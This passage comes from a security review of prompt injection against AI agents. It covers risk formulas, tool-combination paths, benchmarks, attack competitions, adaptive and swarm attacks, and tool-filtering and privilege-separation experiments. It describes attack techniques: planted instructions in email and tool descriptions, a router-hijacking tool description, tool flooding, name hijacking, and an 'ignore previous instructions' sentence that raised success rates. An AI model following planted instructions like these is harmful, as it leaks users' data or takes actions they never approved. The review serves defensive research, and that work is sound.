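Newer versions of the metric solve only some of these problems. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) recalculates the attack surface at each step of a task, counting only the medium- and high-risk tools visible to the agent. This captures the benefit of hiding a tool until the agent needs it. The paper also has a version that weights each tool by its risk. But the metric is still a sum over tools, so it gives no extra weight to dangerous combinations.

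### Repeated exposure

Suppose each planted message the email assistant reads has probability p of making it do what the attacker wants. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success in n encounters is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the earlier formula for repeated tries. With p at 1%, 50 encounters give a 39.5% chance. The risk grows almost linearly at first, so 10 encounters carry nearly ten times the risk of one. Growth then slows because each new encounter matters only if all the earlier ones failed.

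The result depends heavily on the assumption that outcomes are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, the assistant either resists all 50 messages or falls for all 50, and the probability that at least one succeeds is still 1%. This would happen if every message had the same wording and the model always responded to that wording in the same way. Real deployments probably fall between these two cases. For example, one deployment in ten might have a weakness that makes each planted message work 10% of the time, while the other nine always resist. The average success rate for a single message would still be 1%.

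| Planted messages read | Independent outcomes | Weakness in one deployment in ten | Perfectly correlated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 10.0% | 1.0% |

A test that measured only single attempts could not distinguish these columns. In Anthropic's coding test, successes clustered in a minority of scenarios, which looks more like the middle case.

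The exponent n in the formula is the number of hostile texts the agent reads, not the number of steps it takes. If one message in a thousand is planted, the agent must read about 50,000 messages to encounter 50 planted ones. Fifty extra steps of arithmetic on a spreadsheet it has already read add no encounters. Longer action chains should therefore raise exploitability through repeated exposure only when the extra steps bring in more text that attackers can influence.

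### Combinations of tools

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs a source of untrusted text, a store of private data and a way to send the data out. The number of possible routes is the product of the three:

paths = untrusted sources × private stores × outbound tools

Suppose the email assistant reads untrusted text from incoming mail, shared files and webpages. It has two private stores, the mailbox and a private drive, and it can send data out by email or in a web request. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths. Another outbound tool, such as one that posts to a chat service, adds six paths, because it combines with each of the six pairs of source and store. Another untrusted source adds four. A calculator adds none, although it also counts as one more tool.

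If an agent gains tools of all three kinds at the same rate, the number of paths grows with the cube of the number of tools. Adding one tool of each kind to the assistant raises its total from 12 paths to 36. A single product can also fill several roles, so counting it as one tool can hide a complete path. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes a GitHub MCP server that could read public issues filed by anyone, read private code repositories and publish data from them in a proposed code change.

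Twelve paths do not make an attack 12 times as likely to succeed, because the paths share steps. If the model ignores an instruction in an email, all four paths that begin with email fail. An attacker with a good path may also gain nothing from an extra one. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) rates a set of alternative paths by the easiest one. By this measure, a new outbound tool raises exploitability only if it is easier to abuse than the existing ones.

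*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to assessing a particular deployment. An analyst lists the objectives an attacker must achieve, rates each route to them, and scores each objective by its easiest route. The attacker must achieve every objective, so the overall likelihood is that of the hardest one. The analyst also looks at total exposure across all routes, in case several comparable routes matter together.

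In their example, a developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to answer customer email for a booking service. A malicious customer wants other customers' records and must both steer the agent and get the data out. The risk scored 9, the top of the scale. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access blocked one route for the data, but the score stayed at 9 because the agent could still send email or put the data in an image address that the developer's chat program would load automatically. The score fell to 3 only with both a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on outgoing links.

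These scores come from expert ratings, not from attacks on the agent. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that judging risk by the easiest route may underestimate it when several moderate routes interact. The example still shows how path counts can mislead someone trying to reduce risk. Removing one of two outbound tools halves the number of paths but may barely slow an attacker, while removing both blocks the theft.

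### Thresholds

The product of sources, stores and outbound tools is zero if any of the three is missing. This is the reasoning behind the lethal trifecta. Willison argues that any agent with all three is open to data theft, and he advises users to avoid the combination because no defence reliably stops a model from following planted instructions.

This predicts a jump instead of steady growth. An agent could gain 20 tools that read private files and still have no route for data theft, until it gains a web tool that both reads strangers' pages and sends requests. It is hard to tell whether an agent has crossed that threshold because, as Willison notes, even loading an image or offering the user a link can carry stolen data out.

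Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. An agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like the one used here. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders (BC), work in a test environment without real data (AC), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (AB). Under the last option, an approval step can determine whether the agent crosses the threshold. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

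An agent may also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it browses the internet first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted text it read online is still in its context, so the switch works only if the agent can no longer do anything harmful with what it finds in those systems. Blocking messages to outsiders would not be enough if the agent could still delete internal records.

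Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state, which the trifecta leaves out. But he objected to Meta's diagram for labelling every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm without access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B may freely write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

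The reply answers the objection but complicates the rule. Suppose an agent reads public comments and can delete posts from a company's website, but has no access to confidential data. On Ayzenberg's reading, the website is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties, with the delete tool supplying both B and C. Untrusted input and one consequential tool are therefore enough for sabotage, whereas theft also requires something private to steal. Developers who apply the rule by counting tools could easily miss this.

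### Combining the patterns

A single product can show where each change to an agent might have its effect. It regroups the stages of an attack into four factors:

P(one attempt succeeds) = P(agent reads the attack) × P(model follows it, given read) × P(agent has the needed tool, given followed) × P(nothing stops the action, given all of these)

This is an unvalidated illustration that covers only exploitability. Suppose the email assistant reads half of the planted messages and the model follows 2% of those it reads. The assistant has the send tool, so that factor is 1, and the user fails to stop 30% of harmful requests. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The table uses these invented figures and assumes that attempts are independent.

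| Configuration | Read | Followed | Tool available | Not stopped | One attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed for sending | 50% | 2% | 100% | 30% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| Same, plus a calculator | 50% | 2% | 100% | 30% | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| Same, but the assistant reads all mail | 100% | 2% | 100% | 30% | 0.6% | 26.0% |
| Same, plus a web tool without approval | 50% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 39.5% |
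| No approval for anything | 50% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 39.5% |
| No way to send data out | 50% | 2% | 0% | n/a | 0% | 0% |

The web tool has the same effect as removing approval altogether, if attackers know to use it. The assistant could already send data out, so the new tool doesn't change the third factor. It raises the fourth by giving attackers a way around the approval step. A study that varied only the number of tools might attribute this increase to tool count, when a gap in the approval rules caused it.

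The third factor also behaves differently under repetition, because an agent that lacks the needed tool will lack it on every attempt. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a target has the tool, and the other factors together give a 1% chance of success per attempt. The probability of success after 500 attempts is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.99^500), or 49.7%. Multiplying each attempt's 1% by the 50% would instead give 91.8%, because that would assume the tool could appear between attempts.

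The other factors may also depend on one another, as tool calls and detection did in the LLMail-Inject contest. An approver who sees more requests may read each one less carefully.

Recording where an attack ended can show which factor decided it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) captures the traffic between an agent's software and its language model, then classifies each outcome by the layer that decided it. This can separate an instruction the model refused from a tool call the surrounding software blocked. The experiments also found cases that a simple product of factors handles badly. Sometimes the software blocked a malicious instruction and the model kept trying to achieve the same effect in another way. One planted message can then lead to several attempts at the harmful action, so a control that stops most individual calls may stop fewer complete attacks.

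## Security benchmarks and public attack competitions

Most measured attack success rates come from benchmarks, which test agents against a set of simulated attacks, and from competitions, which invite the public to attack agents. The results depend heavily on the model, where the attack enters and how hard the attacker tries. They provide much less evidence about the effects of tools, action chains or approval steps, because researchers seldom change those while keeping the model and the attack the same.

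### How an agent benchmark works

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 malicious instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review tells the agent to book an appointment. The test starts with the review already fetched and covers only what the agent does next. An agent based on GPT-4 obeyed the malicious instructions in 24% of the cases where it gave a usable response. Adding a fixed sentence that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions raised the rate to 47%.

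*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a fuller simulation in which the agent has to plan and make its own tool calls. Its four environments are an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains invented data, tools that can read or change it, and two kinds of task. User tasks are legitimate requests, such as counting the day's appointments, and injection tasks are an attacker's goals, such as emailing a security code to an outsider.

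The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, which turns 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks into 629 test cases. Each case places the attack text somewhere that an outsider could plausibly write to and that the agent has to read to do its job, such as a calendar entry. When the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects its answer and the final state of the environment to check separately whether it completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent could hijack the judge too.

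The 2024 results varied widely between environments. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of Slack cases. One travel attack never worked. It required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal information, and the agent often did only one. This fits the idea that attacks with more steps have more places to fail.

AgentDojo's original attacks almost never succeed against recent models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports first-try success rates of 0% to 2.2% across seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Researchers still use AgentDojo's environments, but now usually with new attacks or attacker goals.

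Attacks in the same study succeeded more often when the attacker aimed for an incorrect result close to the user's own task. First-try success rose to between 3.4% and 16.4%, and success within three tries rose to between 7.5% and 32.4%. Attacks with the original goals succeeded at nearly the same rate against GPT-5.6 Sol (0.8%) and Claude Opus 5 (0.7%), but the closer goals raised those rates to 13.7% and 3.4%. The near-zero rates are therefore partly due to how easily a model can spot a request unrelated to its task.

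### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to break AI systems, organised both large agent competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, which ran for a month in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Participants tried to make agents break the rules of their deployment, for example by getting a medical clerk agent to disclose another patient's records or a pharmacy agent to sell insulin at ten times the legal maximum price.

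Dziemian and colleagues ran the later competition, in which participants could attack only through planted text. The competition included 18 scenarios for agents with ordinary tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a graphical interface.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
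| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Route of attack | Chatting with the agent, or planted text | Planted text only |
| What counted as success | Breaking a deployment rule | Usually a harmful action that the final reply concealed |
| Denominator of the main rate | User sessions | Attempts |

In a 2025 attack competition, participants broke every model on every target behaviour. Attacks using planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and attacks through direct chat succeeded in 5.7%. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. One attack per behaviour produced 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks per behaviour produced close to 100% on most models. The replay simulates an attacker with a library of attacks that have each already worked against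 some model.

In 2026, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main phase, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The difference between 27.1% and 8.5% is weak evidence that agents became much safer in a year. One rate is per session and the other per attempt, and attacks that had to stay hidden were harder to pull off. The models, scenarios and participants also changed. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives about 3.4% for 2025 and 3.2% for 2026, which would suggest almost no progress. But this comparison is no more reliable, because it mixes direct and indirect attacks and still uses two definitions of success.

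Even within one competition, a model's rank depends on which attacks are used. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable model in the competition, but in the replay the attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%). Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

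### Capability and robustness

A more capable model might be easier to attack because it is better at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues found this pattern among 2024 models and suggested that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it. However, a more capable model might also be better at recognising that an instruction did not come from its user, which would make it harder to attack.

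The competitions showed only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its vulnerability to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to have slightly lower attack success rates. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. The 2025 organisers also found little consistent relationship.

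Robustness can rise or fall with capability within a single developer's models. In the 2026 competition, the attack success rate was 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the largest. However, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted-text attacks, found a higher rate for GPT-5 (26.3%) than for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). The rate for the newer GPT-5.4 was between the two, at 12.6%.

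Training is a likely reason for the scatter. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack other models by playing against them. OpenAI used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to planted instructions. A developer can therefore improve robustness without making the model better at science.

The weak correlation means that nobody can infer a model's resistance to attack from its general test scores. Researchers who give the strongest model the most autonomy also can't assume that the model's own effect is small or goes in a particular direction. Capability could still increase risk in a deployment, because people tend to give capable models more tools and less supervision, and the competitions did not reproduce that.

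### Where the attack enters

Benchmarks usually put the attack in a tool's output, such as the text of an email. An attacker who controls an MCP server can also put the attack in a tool's description, which the agent reads before deciding which tool to call. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same models look safe in both cases.

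They ran 13 models in AgentDojo's four environments. In each test, they inserted identical text into either the output or the description of a tool the attacker controlled. The user's task, the attacker's goal, the tools and the success check stayed the same.

| Model | Attack in tool output | Attack in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
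| Average of 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

The averages for the two entry points are fairly close, but the model rankings differ widely. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) swapped order when the attack moved from one entry point to the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank on one entry point barely predicted its rank on the other.

Testing only tool outputs understated the worse of the two rates by 9.1 percentage points on average, but a few models accounted for most of this gap. The median gap was 1.4 points, and the average fell to 2.1 points without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. The study used one main family of attack text and only two entry points, and some of its results rest on as few as 25 runs.

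Each model's weaker entry point was fairly stable across environments. Results from three environments correctly predicted which entry point would be weaker in the fourth 76.9% of the time. With 13 models, the confidence interval was wide, from 59.6% to 92.3%.

Some defences also protected only one entry point. On a set of banking tasks, repeating the user's request after each tool call cut the success rate of attacks in tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%. Attacks in tool descriptions succeeded 51.1% of the time without this defence and 54.6% with it.

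These results complicate any count of entry points, because the effect of a new entry point depends on the model. Suppose the email assistant's owner connects a new MCP server that turns out to be malicious. The server's tool descriptions may add little to the danger from incoming mail if the assistant runs on GPT-4.1, but they may be by far the easiest way in if it runs on Gemini 3 Flash. A formula that gives each entry point a fixed weight, whatever the model, would therefore be wrong for at least one of these assistants.

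### How hard the attacker tries

A fixed attack text gives an attacker one chance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees how the agent responded and revises the text. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 1,024 web-browsing tasks, starting with malicious instructions from an existing benchmark and from real webpages. If the original text failed, language models used the agent's run to rewrite it, for up to 64 tries in total.

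| Model | Original text | Within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |

With the original attack texts, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.5 a quarter as often as against Claude Sonnet 5. After they adapted the texts, they succeeded on more than twice as many tasks against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5. The formula for repeated independent tries would not have predicted this reversal. At the original success rates, it predicts that attackers would succeed at least once in 64 tries on about 27% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and about 73% against Sonnet 5.

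Many of these attacks only changed the agent's answer. For goals that required the agent to change something in an application, the adapted rates were 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5, but they stayed between 59% and 92% for the other five models.

Attack success also depends on which model writes the attacks. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used language models to search for attacks on 80 pairs of AgentDojo tasks, looking for wording that would work across many tasks. Against GPT-5, the success rate was 0.4% when GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks and 4.7% when GPT-5 did.

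The 4.7% also understates how often attackers can succeed by repeating the search. When Hofer and colleagues ran the whole search four times, at least one attack succeeded on 30% of the task pairs. Attackers could not easily avoid this work by practising on a small public model, because character strings that the researchers optimised against Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

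Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker many more resources. It used eight teams of two attacking agents, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each swarm could query the target up to 320 times. The study covered 100 simulated scenarios and counted a scenario as broken if any attempt made the target call a particular unrelated tool with the right inputs.

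| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly secure against the weaker attacker but failed in a third of scenarios against a stronger attacker with about twice as many queries. Kurakin and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of replayed attacks from Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models, so resisting those attacks doesn't mean a model can withstand new ones.

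The swarm's success rates probably overstate the danger to a real product. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' external defences and chose mostly harmless target actions, which a model has less reason to refuse. In a smaller test, they kept Gemini 3.6 Flash's external defences on and attacked it in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The swarm method succeeded in six within 25 queries, while a published attack tool succeeded in two.

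Comparing two deployment configurations requires holding the attacker's effort constant. Suppose a researcher develops attacks against an email assistant with five tools, then replays them against the same assistant with ten. The ten-tool version may look safer only because nobody adapted the attacks to it. A fair test would give the attacker the same model, the same number of queries and a fresh chance to adapt in each configuration.

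### What the tests hold fixed

Benchmarks and competitions mostly measure one of the previous section's four factors, which is whether the model follows an attack it has read. Their designers place the attack text where the agent will probably read it, supply the tool the attacker needs, and let the tool call run without anyone's approval. This is a sensible way to compare models, but a deployment's configuration affects the other three factors most directly.

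It is tempting to recover the effect of configuration by comparing different parts of a benchmark. AgentDojo's environments have different numbers of tools, and Sakib and colleagues attacked the same 13 models in all four. These are their average success rates for attacks in tool outputs:

| Environment | Tools | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 11 | 38.7% |
| Slack | 11 | 58.2% |
| Workspace | 24 | 10.2% |
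| Travel | 28 | 42.8% |

Banking and Slack have the same number of tools, yet their rates differ by almost 20 percentage points. Workspace has more than twice as many tools and by far the lowest rate. The environments also have different user tasks, attacker goals and hostile text, so this comparison doesn't show that extra tools make an agent safer. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that Slack is so vulnerable because attackers control a large share of what its tools return.

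Success rates for different kinds of agent in the 2026 competition are also hard to compare, because each kind had its own scenarios and harmful actions. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents with ordinary tools, 3.13% against agents operating a graphical interface and 2.51% against coding agents. Coding agents can run commands, but their lower rate does not necessarily contradict the idea that powerful tools increase risk. Dziemian and colleagues also suggest that the coding conversations may have resembled material from the models' safety training.

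The tests are even less informative about long action chains. InjecAgent covers one or two steps after the agent reads the attack. The 2026 competition gave the agent a prepared conversation and one more turn, and Kurakin and colleagues scored only the model's next response. Some AgentDojo tasks need as many as 18 tool calls, but the benchmark does not include shorter and longer versions of the same task. Newer benchmarks such as AgentDyn and AgentLAB are more relevant to chain length. Separate tests of coding agents' permission modes vary human approval.

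Combining many benchmarks would not solve this. GPT-5.5's result rose from 0.49% to 65.23% on the same tasks with the same tools, because the attacker became more persistent. A difference of that size between two studies could come from the attacker, the model, the entry point or the unit of measurement. An analyst could attribute it to tools or approval steps only if the studies matched on everything else, and the published ones don't.

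The tool filter defence comes closest to a configuration experiment. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the model picks the tools it needs for the user's task and loses access to the rest. In the original AgentDojo tests, this cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something. The filter cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of cases.

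Sakib and colleagues tested a version of the filter on three models in the banking environment. No attack succeeded through either tool outputs or tool descriptions, but the agents completed 27.1% of user tasks, down from 64.6%. Some of the security gain may therefore have come from leaving agents without the tools they needed for those tasks.

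## Experiments on the number and kind of tools

A tool can add risk as an exit point, an entry point or both. Experiments that keep the attack the same and change the tools show both effects. They provide much more evidence about which tools are dangerous than about how many tools an agent can safely have. Few of them let the attacker adapt to the new tool set.

### Hiding risky tools

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* tests Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), a method that decides which tools the agent can see at each step. Every tool has a record of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. RACG works out a chain of tools that leads to the user's goal and shows the agent only the next part of the chain. If the next tool is risky, RACG hides it until a trusted step has authorised its use. For example, an assistant cannot see the send tool until a check has confirmed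 the recipient.

The study's plain attack surface is the number of medium- and high-risk tools visible at each step. Its weighted attack surface counts each medium-risk tool as 1 and each high-risk tool as 4. The study rates read-only tools as low risk, so they add nothing to either total. Both measures therefore count exit points and ignore entry points, even though most attacks on an email assistant would arrive through a tool that reads email.

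The benchmark has 182 tasks and a catalogue of 100 mock tools for calendars, email and files. 102 of the tasks are ordinary. In the other 80, a risky tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. The researchers planted three versions of an attack in each of those 80, giving 240 trials per method. They first replaced the language model with a script that always follows a planted instruction if the tool named in it is visible to the script.

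| Tools the scripted agent could see | Plain attack surface | Weighted attack surface | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's keywords | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
| Those it had the information to run | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| The next step toward the goal | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| The next step, with RACG's authorisation check | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

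Keyword matching hid about nine in ten risky tools but stopped no attacks, because the tool each attack needed was still visible. Between the last two rows, the plain attack surface hardly changed, but the success rate fell from 25% to zero. The size of the attack surface therefore predicted the success rate poorly, even with an agent that always obeyed.

The researchers then tested seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier, but only with the last two methods. They left out the full catalogue because it used about 22 times as much text per task as RACG, and they had already used the script to measure how often the full catalogue let attacks through. The study therefore doesn't compare all tools with filtered tools on a real model.

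All seven models made the harmful call in exactly 25% of trials without the authorisation check and in none with it. The 25% matches the share of tasks (20 of 80) in which the researchers built a risky shortcut. They also forced the models to select a tool wherever the hosting service allowed it, so a model that could see only the risky tool had little chance to refuse. The result confirms that an agent cannot call a tool it cannot see, but it provides almost no evidence about how a model behaves when it has more or fewer tools to choose from.

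RACG's protection also depends on who can grant authorisation. In another 240 trials, the researchers let the planted text record the action as authorised, and the attack success rate under RACG rose from zero to 25%. The email assistant would have this weakness if its software accepted a claim in an email as confirmation of a recipient.

### Letting a model choose the tools

AgentDojo's tool filter is simpler, because the model picks its tools once, before it reads any untrusted text. The filter blocked most attacks in later tests, but its effect on the agent's ability to complete its tasks varied between them.

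- In *NOMOS* (2026), the filter cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 11.8%. With no attack present, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 79.2% to 58.3%.
- In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time with the filter, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before (69.7% against 67.1%).
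- In *AgentSentry* (2026), no attack succeeded against Qwen3-Max with the filter on, but the agent completed only 6.2% of its ordinary tasks, down from 85.6%.
- *VeriGrey* (2026) added the filter to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The filter prevented many attacks, and the agent still produced a patch every time.

Qwen3-Max's perfect security score is not evidence that a smaller tool set makes a useful agent safer, because the agent completed only 6% of its tasks. Any study of tool count therefore needs to report both task completion and attack success.

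Removing the wrong tool can also leave an attack just as effective. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents that manage computer networks. In its tests, blocking the one tool that could change a network's configuration cut the rate of unsafe actions from 79% to zero for attacks that tried to make the agent dismiss a security problem. Attacks that sought sensitive information still worked every time, because the agent could still look up the network's layout.

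*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) measured attack success with different ways of presenting tools through MCP. The simulated system had 12 servers and 42 tools, and the agent ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. In one configuration, a separate router picked about 2.4 tools for each task before the agent started.

| How the agent got its tools | Attack success rate in 108 runs |
|---|---|
| It saw every tool description | 14.8% |
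| It searched for tools and wrote a script to call them | 9.3% |
| A router picked about 2.4 tools, and the agent wrote a script | 0.0% |

These rates correspond to 16, 10 and 0 successful runs. The difference between the first two is small enough that it could be noise. The zero is more informative, but Rai attributes it largely to the tools the attacker wanted being usually unavailable. The attacks had fixed goals, so the pilot does not show what would happen if an attacker chose a goal that the remaining tools could achieve. The pilot also used only six tasks and one agent, and only one style of attack text succeeded.

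### Misleading the router

A router chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so someone who can add a tool to the catalogue can try to influence the choice. Rai added one malicious tool whose description said to select it for every task. A general-purpose language model used as the router picked it in 39 of 39 tasks. Two gentler descriptions never worked. A smaller model that Rai had trained to score each tool separately still picked the malicious one in 62% of tasks.

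*Les Dissonances* (2025), a study of malicious tools that steal data from other tools, found the same weakness in AgentDojo's filter. The filter was the most effective defence tested, but when the researchers added to a malicious tool's description that the tool was helpful and necessary, attacks succeeded about as often as with no defence. The filter also made mistakes that no attacker had caused. It once removed a search engine from an agent that needed to look up stock prices.

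An attacker can also keep genuine tools from reaching the agent. Large tool catalogues usually have a search step that retrieves a handful of tools for the agent to choose from. In *ToolFlood* (2026), the attacker adds enough tools with relevant-looking descriptions to crowd the genuine ones out of the search results. When GPT-4o made the choice, the attack succeeded 84.8% of the time, and the model declined to call any tool in only 7% of cases.

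A tool filter therefore works well against an attacker who can only plant text in emails or webpages, because it chooses the tools before the agent reads that text. It is much weaker against an attacker who can publish a tool. Rai concludes that no system should treat a router's choice as permission to act.

### Separating reading from sending

Developers can also keep a dangerous tool in the system but take it away from the agent that reads untrusted text. Cheng and Tsao tested this in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), using attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest. They removed duplicates from the attacks that had succeeded in the contest's first phase and ran the remaining 22,899 against a single OpenClaw agent that used GPT-5-mini and could send email. Of these, 649 (2.83%) succeeded.

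Cheng and Tsao then split the work between two agents. The reader sees the raw email but can only store a summary of it. The actor works from that summary alone and can send email. A further defence requires summaries to follow a fixed JSON format, with separate fields for the sender, subject, content and action items. They reran the 649 successful attacks against each combination.

| Configuration | Successes out of 649 | Share |
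|---|---|---|
| Single agent (the run that selected the attacks) | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with JSON summaries | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with JSON summaries | 0 | 0% |

The drop from 649 to 2 exaggerates the benefit because the test used only attacks that had already succeeded, which guarantees the 100% in the first row. A language model can respond differently to the same text on different runs, so some of these attacks would probably have failed the second time even with no defence. Cheng and Tsao do not report a repeat run on the unchanged agent. About 18 of the 649 would have worked again if all 22,899 attacks had been equally likely to succeed, and all 649 would have if success had depended entirely on the wording. The real baseline is probably between these figures. Two successes is below even the lower one, so splitting the agents very likely helped.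 The effect of the JSON format alone is harder to judge.

The selection also excluded the 22,250 attacks that failed against the single agent. Some of them might have worked against two agents, for example because their instructions looked like ordinary action items and would survive in a summary. Cheng and Tsao convert the two successes into a rate of 0.009% for the full set of attacks, which assumes that none of the excluded attacks would have succeeded.

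Nobody adapted the attacks to the new design either. With both defences on, 63.7% of the reader's summaries still contained some of the injected content, so an attacker who knew about the split could try to use the summaries to influence the actor. The experiment also changed two things at once, giving the actor a rewritten version of each email and a different set of tools. It did not measure how well the two agents handled ordinary mail.

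Even so, the design shows why an inventory of tools can mislead. The system could send email before and after the split, so a count of its exit points would have stayed the same. The split changed whether untrusted text and the send tool shared a context, which is also the concern behind Meta's Rule of Two.

### Tool descriptions as entry points

Sakib and colleagues found that some models resist attacks in tool outputs but follow the same text in a tool description. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that add a whole tool. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent visiting it. The attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component, and uses it to register a malicious tool. The tool's description gives the attacker an entry point, and the tool is also an exit point because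 any data the agent passes to it goes to the attacker.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, ranging from searching articles to updating a graphics driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data reached the attacker.

| Malicious tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | User tasks completed |
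|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Description presents it as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Instruction near the start of a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |
| Registered first under a genuine tool's name | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |

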